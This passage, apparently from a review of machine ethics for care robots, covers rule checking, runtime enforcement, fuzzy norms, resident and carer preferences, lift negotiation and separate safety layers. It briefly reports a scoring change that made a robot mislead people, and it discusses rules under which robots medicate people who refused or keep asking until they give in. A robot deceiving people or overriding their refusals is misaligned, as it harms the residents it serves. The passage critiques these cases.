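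Checking the whole rule set exposed a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to a call, so the original rule 3 would have stopped the robot from calling for help when she most needed it. The revised rule bans the call only if she is responsive and refuses. The robot therefore needs a new way to check whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and waiting for an answer.

Designers also have to check that the robot obeys the finished rules. In one imagined design, ALMI finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker produced a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes, one minute too late. Engineers can find such mistakes in a model of the robot before anybody falls.

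An emergency call is a safety function, but ALMI includes it in the same rule set as consent and mealtimes, where another rule or a badly drafted exception can block it. Formal checking found the clash with the smoke alarm from the rules alone, but it found the fault about unconscious people only because somebody had told the software that the robot was supposed to help them. Moving the call outside the rule set would avoid relying on the checker to protect it. However, designers cannot simply make every call compulsory, because a competent adult who has slipped and is unhurt may have good reason to refuse an ambulance.

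### Language models as checkers

Most checking software treats the terms in a rule as unrelated symbols. For example, people take for granted that the robot cannot both open the curtains and leave them closed, but the logical form of the curtain rule does not include this constraint, so it must be added.

Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest such connections for nine systems, including ALMI. One of their examples is a robot that must mute its notifications when its battery is low and also send the user a warning. GPT-4 identified that the robot cannot do both at once. It suggested 103 connections, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted 53 of them. Adding these exposed six new vacuous conflicts and seven new redundant rules.

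Half the suggestions were wrong, so people still had to review them. GPT-4 produced no suggestions for the dressing robot, which had 31 rules and more capabilities than any other system in the test. A current model would probably do better. The reviewers co-wrote the paper, but they had not helped develop the method.

The same paper shows why some automatic checking is necessary. A lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia at home, and checked them by hand. Software later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundant rules. A philosopher and a psychologist used the tools to write 26 rules for the same robot and resolved all the problems the software found. The full method took at least twice as long.

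Language models can also explain a conflict and draft a repair. Checkers often report a problem as a string of events and clock ticks, which means little to a lawyer. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that turns these reports into a description of the situation and two suggested changes. The researchers tested it with two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four rules with the tool, then 25 minutes to repair four rules for a different robot without it.

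Both groups repaired all four rules with the tool and two of the four without it. With so few participants, this is only a first indication that the tool helps, and participants reported syntax errors in some of the suggested rules. Running the checker again will catch those errors and any new conflict, but not a bad trade-off. For example, the tool can suggest removing a rule, and deleting the patient's privacy rule would end the conflict over notifying her caregiver just as a careful compromise would.

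### Applying the rules while the robot works

Most research on SLEEC rules stops before the robot is switched on. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a system called SLEEC@run.time that applies the rules during operation. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary software and repeats four steps:

1. **Monitor.** It collects sensor readings and turns them into the conditions used in the rules. A room at 26°C or above, for example, counts as "too warm".
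2. **Analyse.** It works out which rules and exceptions apply.
3. **Plan.** It produces a list of obligations, with any delays or deadlines.
4. **Execute.** It translates the obligations into tasks, which the robot carries out ahead of anything else it had planned.

Staff can replace the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software, even while it is running.

The test scenario is a rehabilitation centre where a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and an exercise programme. Nine rules cover training, meals, and requests for food or personal data. At the start of a session, the robot greets the patient in her own language and begins. If she cares about privacy, it closes the door first. If the room is also too warm, it asks her permission to leave the door open, and if she refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting. Because the patient's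 preference is one of the conditions, the robot can treat two patients differently under the same rules, which the Andersons' principle does not allow for.

The exercise rule has three exceptions. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise:

- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages her,
- unless it has already encouraged her, in which case it asks on its screen what she would like to do,
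- unless the exercises have caused her physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

A later exception counts only if the earlier ones hold, so the robot considers physical problems only after the patient has done too few repetitions and been encouraged. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse just because a patient was unmotivated. But under this rule, the robot would show the next exercise to a patient who completed all her repetitions and then felt ill.

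The paper acknowledges that severe physical problems belong in the robot's basic mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules. This is sensible, because a list of exceptions is the wrong place to handle an emergency. Since tasks from the rules take precedence over tasks the robot had already planned, designers would also have to make sure that a rule about encouragement could not interrupt an emergency response.

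The mealtime rule has a similar weakness. The robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat, but gently wakes her if she is asleep. If she is in REM sleep, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse. The last exception makes it alert a nurse if she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. As written, this exception applies only to a patient in REM sleep, so one who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder.

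In Calinescu and colleagues' description, by contrast, the outermost exception that holds decides the response. On that reading, the nurse would get an alert whether the patient was asleep or awake. The difference is easy to overlook because the curtain rule gives the same results on both readings. If a care home moved its rules unchanged to a system that reads exceptions the other way, its robot could behave differently.

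### How well it worked

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases by assigning random values to the conditions in the nine rules. They ran the tests on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, but used simulated conditions instead of its sensor readings. A separate computer applied the rules and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. In all 750 cases, the system produced the obligation the rules prescribed.

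The robot received its obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average. Passing data between programs and machines took most of the rest.

| Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 750 cases on a TurtleBot 4 | Every obligation matched the rules | Whether the robot would sense the conditions correctly |
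| Delay in the same cases | 76.1 ms on average | How long the robot takes to carry out the task |
| 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses | Time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses | Little, since published rule sets are far smaller |
| Exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot | ARI carried out the correct response | The other eight rules, and any delays or deadlines |

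A tenth of a second is fast enough to decide whether to close a door. The robot may take longer to act, because it has to reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing. The ARI prototype could not yet handle timing, so it could not apply the exercise rule's one-minute rest or the five-minute limit for waking a patient.

De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the system is effective at enforcing ethical principles defined as rules. The expected answers came from the same nine rules, so the perfect score shows only that the software applies them faithfully. The system got that score even with the faulty mealtime rule.

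There is less evidence that the rules themselves are good. Four academics in computing-related fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules, reviewed these rules in interviews and suggested improvements. One proposed a rule about patients who complain of tiredness. Patients with diabetes and nurses might have noticed other omissions.

### Conditions that hold by degree

The curtain rule treats "undressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false, but a resident may be half dressed and fairly upset. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

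For clothing, the resident says how much each kind of garment contributes to being dressed. In one example, a top counts for 0.4, trousers or a skirt for 0.5, nightwear for 0.8, a dress for 1 and socks for 0.1, and the resident sets a threshold of 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so she counts as dressed, while trousers and socks come to only 0.6. Extra pairs of socks do not raise the total. Each resident can choose different numbers and so has some control over what the rule means.

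For distress, the robot combines age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It classes each reading as partly low, medium or high, and a set of rules links combinations of readings to low, medium or high distress, worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The final score is a weighted average:

distress = (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Dᵢ is the distress level given by rule i, and wᵢ is how well the readings fit that rule. In the worked example, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the resident is undressed.

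The method allows finer distinctions than yes or no, but the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed. It leaves them closed at a score of 0.59 and opens them at 0.61, so the score now has the sharp boundary that the word had before. Where to set that boundary is also a matter of judgement. A mixture of 55% medium and 45% high distress would score 0.635, which is enough to open the curtains, but many people would not call that "highly distressed".

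The physical signs are also a doubtful guide. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi class a heart rate as fully high only above 180 beats per minute. The common formula of 220 minus age predicts that rate as the maximum during hard exercise, so a frightened resident sitting in her bedroom is unlikely to reach it. A fever or a brisk walk could raise her readings when she is content. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with a calculation and have not tried it on a robot.

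### What designers must foresee and robots must sense

Rules with exceptions are easier to inspect than the other methods for choosing a behaviour. A robot could tell the resident that it left her curtains closed because she was undressed and did not seem highly distressed. It could also say what it would have done if she had been dressed, which meets Winfield's standard for a plain answer. A care-home manager can read the rule, disagree with it and have it changed, which would be much harder with the Andersons' ten numerical clauses.

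The drawback is that somebody has to think of every exception. The curtain rule does not account for a room-mate who is undressed, or for a resident who is distressed because a stranger is standing outside her window. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they list as unsolved the problem of knowing when a rule set has enough exceptions. Software can test for dangers that people have described to it, but when no rule applies, the robot cannot distinguish an acceptable situation from one its designers overlooked.

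A robot can follow a correct rule and still choose wrongly if it has the facts wrong. If it judged correctly 95% of the time whether a resident was dressed, and 95% of the time whether she was distressed, and the errors were independent, it would get both right only about 90% of the time, however reliable its logic. Mistaking an undressed resident for a dressed one is worse than the opposite mistake, because it exposes her to anyone outside, while the opposite mistake means she has to ask again.

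The robot's sensing can itself intrude on a resident's privacy. To protect her from being seen through the window, the robot must look closely enough to judge what she is wearing. To find out whether she is distressed, it needs her heart rate and blood pressure. If she values privacy, she may object to this monitoring more than to the open curtains, and she might prefer a robot that simply asks, "Are you dressed?"

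## Whose priorities the robot follows

A robot can follow a ranking, a set of weights or a list of exceptions only after somebody has supplied it. The resident seems the obvious person to supply it, since the robot works in her bedroom and bathroom. Relatives and staff also have a stake, because relatives may have to nurse her after a fall and staff are responsible for her care. Residents can also want the same lift or robot at the same time.

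### What older people and carers want

The case of Louis, who did not want his relatives told about his falls, comes from ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a robot companion for older people living alone. In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) report how the project's 21 focus groups, with 123 participants in three countries, responded to his case and three others. Some groups consisted of older people, some of informal carers such as relatives, and some of paid carers.

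Draper and Sorell had already proposed six values for such robots: autonomy, safety, independence, privacy, social connectedness and enablement, which means helping people to gain or regain abilities. They had argued that autonomy should override the rest. The participants, who had not seen this argument, mostly agreed. In one scenario, Frank, who is 89, has one friend he talks about fishing with. His daughter wants the robot to steer him towards an online fishing forum. One older participant thought the daughter could let him try it but should back off if he didn't like it.

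Safety was the main exception. The predominant feeling in all the groups was that the robot should call for help after a fall, whatever Louis wanted. The most common compromise was to give him time to get up first. Participants would let him choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and whom it called, but would not let him switch the alert off. A Dutch carer suggested that the robot send an alert if he stayed on the same spot for ten minutes, but the groups did not agree on a figure.

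Participants preferred to settle disagreements by talking. Older people tended to speak about compromise, relatives about persuasion, and paid carers about negotiation. Paid carers were the least willing to give way, and one said Louis would have to accept the alert as "the bare minimum" if he wanted their support to stay at home.

Participants doubted that a robot could persuade an older person. Because a robot can repeat itself indefinitely, some feared that it would keep asking until the person gave in, which they regarded as coercion. Participants also worried that a robot might withhold help to change someone's behavior. Marie, who has leg ulcers and is supposed to walk more, could become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her water to make her walk.

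Draper and Sorell wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts among values they had already chosen, and they acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. Focus groups also cannot show how common a view is.

An online survey in the United States measured how much people agree on what a robot may do. The researchers took the position of developers looking for rules that nearly everyone would accept. In their scenario, a patient called Annie refuses her medicine, and respondents chose which of 12 robot actions were permissible. Six actions concerned her privacy, from doing nothing to messaging people on a list she could not change. The other six concerned her autonomy, from accepting her decision to restraining her and giving her the medicine by force. The illness she would develop without the medicine differed across eight versions of the story, from mildly impaired vision to acute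 schizophrenia.

The researchers kept 223 of the 304 responses after checking attention and location. Respondents first ranked the actions by how far each intruded on Annie's autonomy and privacy. Agreement among their rankings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.64 for autonomy and only 0.37 for privacy. More than 75% of respondents agreed on whether the action was permissible in about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness.

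Respondents agreed that the robot may repeat its request and must never restrain her, and that for the three most severe illnesses it may record her refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts. They were divided on whether it may tell anyone when the illness is milder, and on how far it may restrict her when the illness is severe. Developers can use a survey like this to rule out extreme behaviour, but it helps them little with the cases they are most likely to argue about. Respondents' median age was 34 and few worked in health care, so patients and nurses might answer differently.

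Survey respondents did not think that repeating a request violated Annie's autonomy, but the focus groups disliked persistent prompting. These views are compatible because the survey did not specify how many times the robot would ask.

### Finding out what one resident wants

Even a perfect survey would not show what a particular resident wants. The most direct way to find out is to ask her. For *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) held five sessions with each of six people in Canada aged 71 to 82, some of them in couples. In the last two sessions, participants designed rules for what a social robot may tell other people about its owner. All six wanted total control over the rules. Similarly, most of Poulsen and Burmeister's respondents wanted a say in how a robot decides.

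Good rules proved hard to write. Participants mostly wrote broad ones, and one of them, John, expected detailed ones to be "awfully laborious". Valerie's rule was that the robot should not share what she does, where she goes or what she says. Taken literally, it would stop the robot from reporting a fall. Another participant, Don, saw that a broad rule about health information would have a similar problem. He would want the robot to call somebody if he had a heart attack, but would feel quite differently about it mentioning a new prescription. John doubted that anyone could check a set of rules in advance, and feared that a gap might go unnoticed for years, until it led to something embarrassing or dangerous.

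The robot could ask the resident whenever it was unsure, but she would probably tire of the questions. Don suggested a regular review, perhaps weekly, in which the robot lists what it has learned and he sorts it into categories. This would reduce the interruptions but would not help with urgent questions that arise between reviews.

A robot could avoid most of the questions by inferring what a resident wants from what she does. Xi and Oehlberg's participants disagreed about whether it should. Don liked the idea because he could not think of everything himself. Bill and his partner Karen imagined a robot overhearing its owner share news with a close friend and concluding that it could share the news too, without understanding that she would tell only certain friends. Even the participants who were open to a robot learning this way wanted to approve each new rule before the robot used it.

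People also behave differently when they are being watched. Caine and colleagues asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to prepare a surprise party for a caregiver who, in the scenario, was monitoring them through a camera, a stationary robot or a mobile robot. Four of the six people with the camera acted to protect their privacy, compared with two of the twelve with a robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a robot that follows someone around is a more obvious reminder of being watched. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

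If the difference is real, a robot that learns by watching might infer that people do not mind its presence, when they may just not think of it as a camera. Participants also expected to feel less comfortable about showering in a home with such a device. A resident who starts taking shorter showers may be reacting to the robot. If the robot treated this as her normal routine, it would be learning from its own effect on her.

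### Asking relatives and staff

Relatives and staff can help when a resident cannot explain what she wants, but they may disagree with one another. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a study in which Kim and colleagues asked about a robot that films an older adult in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff were concerned about the person's dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming on request. Caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job, even if this infringed on dignity and autonomy.

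A robot that consulted "the staff" might therefore get different answers depending on who was on duty. Kim and colleagues used the findings to design software that analyses how a person's joints move and does not store the camera data. That makes the camera less intrusive, but somebody still has to decide whether it stays on when the resident objects.

Zhong and Schmiedel studied a planned nursing-home robot that would remind residents about therapy sessions and guide them there. They recruited 23 people, including residents, caregivers, therapists and relatives. In interviews, they first asked open questions about what mattered, then showed people cards naming 14 values and asked them to pick the three most important for each of the robot's six tasks. Choosing by task is sensible because a resident may care most about courtesy when the robot reminds her and about safety when it walks beside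 her. The open questions and group discussions were also useful because none of the cards named collaboration, one of the values that Zhong and Schmiedel say earlier research had neglected.

Relatives also have their own interests. Louis's daughters-in-law, who had to look after him, can reasonably claim a say in alerts, but they also wanted the robot to block his online poker. Draper and Sorell's participants generally thought that relatives had no right to overrule how an older person lives, even if that person's choices reduced their inheritance, although some would have limited his gambling. A robot that takes instructions from relatives therefore has to identify which matters they have a say in.

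### When the answer may not be her own

The focus groups accepted that carers might give less weight to the choices of someone who was losing her mental abilities, especially if a choice put her at risk or depended on a reluctant carer's help. But ACCOMPANY designed its robot for people who could still think clearly, so the scenarios did not test how a robot should treat someone with dementia.

Suppose a resident agreed to bathroom monitoring while she was well and now, with dementia, pushes the robot out of the room. She may have forgotten why she agreed, or she may have changed her mind. The robot can't reliably tell which, and asking her again may produce a different answer each time. Someone who knows her should decide whether her earlier agreement still applies. Until then, the robot could wait outside and listen, which respects her present refusal without leaving her entirely alone.

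A resident may also be thinking clearly but answering under pressure. Draper and Sorell point out that a carer who wanted to hide poor care could make an older person switch off the robot's monitoring. They cite research in which 2.6% of people aged 66 and over in private households reported mistreatment by a relative, close friend or care worker in the previous year.

As a compromise, they suggest letting people interrupt monitoring only for short or clearly defined periods. They argue that even if a carer abused this option, the resident might be no worse off than without a robot. That is true only if nobody relies on the robot. If her daughter visits less often because she believes the robot is watching, the resident could be worse off.

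People can also be pressured into agreements made in advance. Some participants assumed that Louis and Marie had accepted certain terms when the robot arrived and could reasonably be expected to keep to them. One relative suggested that people should sign to say they were having the robot instead of going into a care home, but someone facing that choice might accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

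Draper and Sorell want a more careful process. The provider would explain what the robot can do and how the person can refuse its help, and ask her which functions would be useful. She could try living with the robot and then without it, and she could normally forbid it to share data with particular people. If she repeatedly ignored the agreement, the provider would discuss this with her, since the agreement itself might be the problem.

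### Two robots and one lift

When two people want the same thing, a robot cannot do what each of them prefers. Robots could negotiate in such cases, but Autili and colleagues note that research on automated negotiation has mostly concerned prices and resource allocation. In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues describe a system that negotiates using people's ethical preferences.

In their example, two robots are taking passengers in wheelchairs through an airport. Alice has an injured leg. Bob is elderly and about to miss his flight. The lift has room for only one wheelchair and its robot, so the robots negotiate over who goes first:

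1. **Profiles.** Each passenger has an ethical profile, which grades statements such as "give precedence to elderly people". The grades can differ between places. At the airport, Alice gives 2 to elderly people, 3 to injured people and 5 to people in an emergency.
2. **Conditions.** Each passenger tells the robot which conditions apply to them, and the robot can add others, such as a flight that is about to leave.
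3. **Offers.** One robot asks to use the lift first and discloses one of its passenger's conditions. The robots take turns, and each new offer adds one more condition.
4. **Acceptance.** The robot that receives an offer evaluates it using its own passenger's grades. It accepts if the other passenger's disclosed conditions score higher than all of its own passenger's conditions.

The acceptance test can be written as:

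U = (grades for the other passenger's disclosed conditions) − (grades for one's own passenger's conditions)

The robot accepts if U is greater than 0. Alice's own conditions total 4, with 3 for her injury and 1 for her fear of flying. Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly, which is worth 2 to Alice. U is −2, so her robot refuses and replies that she is injured. Bob's robot also refuses and adds that he is in an emergency. His conditions now total 7 by Alice's grades, so U is 3 and her robot lets him go first.

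Alice gives way only because her own grades favour Bob, not because Bob thinks his flight is important. The same grades apply to her, so she cannot give her injured leg more weight than she would give a stranger's.

Memon and colleagues tested the system on two small wheeled robots with ten invented users. They ran all 45 possible pairs of users four times each in an airport scenario and a hospital scenario. Within each scenario, a pair got the same result every time. The robots reached agreement for 35 pairs (77.8%) in the airport and 33 pairs (73.3%) in the hospital, and a negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average. For 16 pairs, the result differed between the two scenarios.

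The rate of agreement depends on how generous the researchers made their ten users, so it does not predict how often real passengers or care-home residents would agree.

When neither robot will give way, both follow a built-in rule, such as first come, first served. The robot that loses waits, finds another lift or changes its plan. Memon and colleagues treat this rule as part of hard ethics, although queueing is usually a custom rather than a law. In about a quarter of the runs, the rule determined who went first, rather than the passengers' ethical preferences.

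The acceptance test can also let the starting order decide between two considerate people. If an injured woman gives a grade of 5 to elderly people and 1 to injured people, and an elderly man does the reverse, each would let the other go first, so the lift would go to whoever's robot makes the first offer. This does not seem to have happened with the invented users, because the starting order never changed the result. Someone who gave high grades only to her own conditions would rarely give way, and considerate people would often give way to her.

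### One robot and two users

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method for a single robot that a second person interrupts. In its example, the robot is guiding a woman, also called Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when an elderly man, again called Bob, asks it to take him to the pharmacy.

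The robot loads Bob's profile and produces offers for the two users in turn, starting with Bob because he is interrupting. His age is worth 2 by Alice's grades, while her own conditions are worth 7 (4 for the child and 3 for the urgency), so the robot rejects his offer. If it next discloses Alice's child, that is worth 5 by Bob's grades, and his age is worth only 4. The robot then accepts the offer on Bob's behalf, stays with Alice and deletes Bob's data.

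Neither user learns about the other's conditions, which is an improvement on having two robots exchange details of their passengers' health. But if both users are considerate, the robot would abandon the person it was already helping, because the interrupting user's offer comes first.

Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and tested all 45 pairs in simulation, running each pair twice so that each user interrupted the other once. They worked out the expected result of each case by hand beforehand, and the robot's decision matched it in all 90. In separate speed tests, the robot took between about 1 and 1.6 seconds to decide, including about one second to prepare to handle the second user's data.

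Like the perfect score in De Sanctis and colleagues' tests, this result shows only that the software follows its inputs correctly, because the expected results came from the same profiles the robot used. The check is still useful, since a program that switches between two people could easily score an offer with the wrong person's grades. Researchers could test whether real users would think the decisions fair by asking people to fill in their own profiles and say who should go first in a series of cases, then comparing their answers with the robot's.

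The robot also needs true information. Someone in a hurry could falsely claim an emergency. Reichert and colleagues would have the robot verify some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but they leave deliberate deception largely to future work. They also have not settled how to handle more than two people, for example when several newcomers agree that one of them should go first but the person the robot is helping disagrees.

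Neither system could resolve Louis's disagreement with his family. The preferences in both systems concern who goes first, and each successful negotiation has a winner and a loser. In the focus groups' compromise, the robot waits for a while and then calls someone Louis has chosen, which gives each side part of what it wants. To reach that compromise, a robot would have to offer changes to its behaviour, such as a longer or shorter wait before calling.

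### Leaving the decision to people

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) argue that people should make the moral choice and the robot should carry it out by following rules written beforehand. They use a *decision ladder*, a diagram that separates automatic responses, rule-following and reasoning about consequences. A robot can notice that a resident has refused medicine that is due, but people such as doctors, nurses, carers and patients should decide how to weigh the harm of missing a dose against her autonomy.

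Townsend and colleagues illustrate this with SLEEC rules for a robot whose user refuses her medicine:

| Medicine | Example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | Asthma inhaler | Administers it and calls for support within one minute |
| Critical but less urgent | Antibiotic | Administers it and calls for support within two hours |
| Not critical | Vitamin tablet | Accepts the refusal and counts it |
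| Not critical, after ten refusals | Vitamin tablet | Calls for support and restarts the count |

The first two rules are troubling because they tell the robot to give someone medicine they have refused. Calling for support is much easier to defend. Townsend and colleagues do not say that the robot should use force. Respondents in the American survey rejected force for all eight illnesses, although none of them was fatal and a missed inhaler could be.

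The written and coded versions of the rules also differ. In the written version, the two-hour limit applies to critical medicines of moderate or low urgency. In the code, it applies only to those of low urgency, so the robot would have one minute to act on a critical medicine of moderate urgency. People could therefore approve one rule while the robot followed another, so they should also see what the robot does in a few test cases.

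Townsend and colleagues invented this case and had not yet asked doctors, carers or patients to decide it. They suggest that the people who decide should imagine not knowing whether they will be the patient or the carer, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. This might make a carer less likely to favour her own convenience, but she could still misjudge how much a particular resident minds.

The users of the two negotiation systems also make moral choices beforehand, when they grade their preferences. But a negotiating robot adds up those grades and may reach outcomes that nobody has considered, whereas Townsend and colleagues want people to consider each kind of conflict and approve the outcome. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that moral factors often combine in ways that a sum cannot capture. For example, being elderly and having an injured leg might together matter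 much more than the sum of their grades, or hardly more than the injury alone.

### When there is time to ask

How long a decision can wait matters more than how quickly a robot can make it. An automated negotiation takes about a second, but two people waiting for a lift can usually spend ten seconds talking it over themselves. However, Memon and colleagues say that people may not share a language, or may be too shy or unwell to discuss their needs with a stranger. They would still let users take back control and negotiate directly where possible. A care-home robot could do this by asking both residents whether they want to settle the matter themselves.

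If a resident refuses an antibiotic, two hours should be long enough for the robot to reach a nurse. A refused vitamin tablet can wait for a weekly review. If she refuses an inhaler, the robot has about a minute, so it can ask her what is wrong while it calls for help, but it cannot consult her family and weigh their answers.

The resident can usually tell the robot at the bathroom door whether she wants it to come in. If she is confused and no staff member is free, the robot has to rely on an answer that she or someone else gave earlier. If it then hears her fall and she does not respond, it has no time to negotiate. Most participants in the focus groups would want it to call for help, even if she had once told it not to.

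## Keeping safety functions outside the choice

A robot about to hit someone has no time to consult anybody, and nobody's priorities should affect whether it stops. Designers could give safety so much weight in the robot's scoring that it nearly always overrides other values, or they could exclude unsafe actions before scoring.

### Why a large weight is not enough

Suppose a robot is delivering lunch and finds a resident sitting with her legs stretched across the corridor. It can wait until she moves, or squeeze past with some chance p of running into her feet. Let the safety score be the chance of not hitting her, so waiting scores 1 and squeezing past scores 1 − p. On her other values taken together, waiting scores 0.1, because lunch will be late and cold, and squeezing past scores 0.9. If safety has weight w, the totals are:

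V(wait) = w + 0.1(1 − w)

V(squeeze past) = w(1 − p) + 0.9(1 − w)

If the weight on safety, w, is 0.9 and the probability of hitting her, p, is 5%, squeezing past scores 0.945 and the alternative scores 0.91. In general, the robot squeezes past whenever p is less than 0.8(1 − w)/w.

| Weight on safety | Risk of hitting her that the robot will accept |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Up to 8.9% (1 in 11) |
| 0.99 | Up to 0.81% (1 in 124) |
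| 0.999 | Up to 0.08% (1 in 1,249) |

A larger weight reduces the risk the robot will accept, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. Even with a weight of 0.999, a robot that took the highest risk this allowed ten times a day would hit somebody about every four months. That limit also depends on the other scores. If lunch were less urgent, the robot would accept less risk to the resident's feet.

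This problem is worse in reinforcement learning because rewards add up over time. If a collision subtracts 1,000 points and each delivery adds one, a robot scores higher by causing a collision that lets it make 1,001 extra deliveries.

With exclusion, the robot rules out squeezing past whenever the gap is narrower than a set limit, however well the action would score on other values. This sets a minimum level of safety that the software handling values cannot lower. Some risk remains, because a robot that refused all risk could never move near people, but the amount no longer depends on how late lunch is.

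Keeping a safety function outside the choice can stop a robot from preventing a greater harm. In the replies to critics that Poulsen and colleagues collected, the Andersons describe a robot looking after a young child who is about to run in front of a speeding car. They think it might be right for the robot to push him over, which would hurt him but save him from the car. A robot with an absolute rule against striking people could not do this. However, a robot allowed to push people would also do so when it had misjudged the car's path. For a robot that delivers lunch, such mistakes would probably be far more common than rescues.

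### Where the limit acts

The *safety layer* is the hardware and software that carry out the safety functions and can overrule the rest of the robot. Poulsen and colleagues put fixed values in one part of the robot's software and adjustable values in another, but they do not describe the signals that pass between the two parts. Designers can connect the parts in three main ways, and one robot can use all three.

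| Where the limit acts | What the safety layer receives | What it sends back | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | The list of candidate behaviours | The same list without the unsafe ones | The robot stays where it is and calls staff |
| After the choice | One command, such as a speed | The same command, a corrected one or a refusal | The robot brakes or carries out another backup manoeuvre |
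| On separate hardware | Motion commands, and readings from its own sensors | Power for the motors, and a status message | The motors lose power and the brakes close |

Suppose the resident at risk of falling is standing in the bathroom doorway, and the robot cannot get past without touching her. Before the value software chooses, the safety layer removes "go in and watch" from its options. The value software then chooses between waiting outside and leaving, using her priorities as usual.

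Sometimes the list will be empty, so designers have to decide beforehand what the robot does in that case. Ben Byford, another contributor to the replies, warns that a system with only safety features may do nothing in a situation its designers did not foresee. Calling staff at least lets somebody know that the robot is stuck.

The main weakness of this arrangement is timing. The doorway may be clear when the robot decides to go in, but the resident may step back into it a second later. A robot that moves among people therefore also needs a check on each movement.

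After the robot has chosen an action, the safety layer checks every command, many times a second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes a typical filter. It takes the machine's current state and the desired command, and outputs the command that the machine carries out. Engineers define the permitted states beforehand, so those states are not inputs. The filter works the same way whether the command comes from a joystick, a ranking of values or a language model.

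Designers can put the safety functions on a second, simpler computer with its own distance sensor and wheel-speed measurement. If a filter shared a computer with the value software, it could fail when that computer crashed, and a programming error or a hacker could change its limits. The motors have power only while the safety computer keeps sending a signal. If the safety computer crashes, the signal stops and spring-loaded brakes close.

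The value software can read the safety computer's status, so the robot can tell a resident why it has stopped. It has no connection for writing new limits. A scoring change like the one that made Vanderelst and Winfield's robot mislead people could still make this robot mislead them, but it could not disable the brakes.

Shared parts weaken the separation. If both computers rely on one camera, a smear on the lens can affect both of them.

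If a resident wants the robot to stay further away than the safety limit requires, the value software can store her preferred distance, such as 1.5 metres, and steer accordingly. She doesn't need access to the safety computer, which still enforces its own shorter distance.

### When the wheelchair should take over

Poulsen's self-driving wheelchair, which locks its user out of the controls when she is about to hit something, uses the second arrangement. Poulsen gives no distance for this, but designers can work out the minimum from the chair's speed and brakes. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the braking rate, then:

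stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

A chair travelling at 1.0 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1.0 m/s², stops in 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. At half that speed it stops in 0.225 metres, less than a third of the distance.

A chair that always locked its user out at 0.7 metres would avoid hitting a stationary person even at full speed. It would also lock her out as she crept up to the dining table. Designers can avoid much of this nuisance by making the distance depend on speed. They could also allow a smaller gap for furniture than for people, but the sensors would then have to reliably distinguish a table leg from a person's leg.

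The delay is a practical reason to keep the value software out of braking decisions. The chair would travel another 10 centimetres during the longest delay in De Sanctis and colleagues' tests. If it waited for a simulator as slow as Vanderelst and Winfield's, it could travel a metre before it started to brake, which is more than its stopping distance.

### A speed limit that tightens with distance

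Locking the user out is abrupt and takes away all her control, even when slowing down would have been enough. A *control barrier function* is gentler because it lowers the permitted speed as the chair gets closer to someone. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to Nagumo's work in the 1940s.

The designer chooses a quantity h that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe. If d is the distance to the nearest person and the chair must stay at least 0.5 metres away, then h = d − 0.5. Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge of the safe region, where h must not fall any further. The modern condition applies everywhere, and allows h to fall only slowly when it is small:

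rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer also chooses α, which is 1 per second in this example. Ames and colleagues allow more complicated functions in place of αh, but the simple form is still in use, for example in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). If the person is standing still and the chair is heading straight for her, h falls at the chair's speed v, so the condition becomes:

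v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

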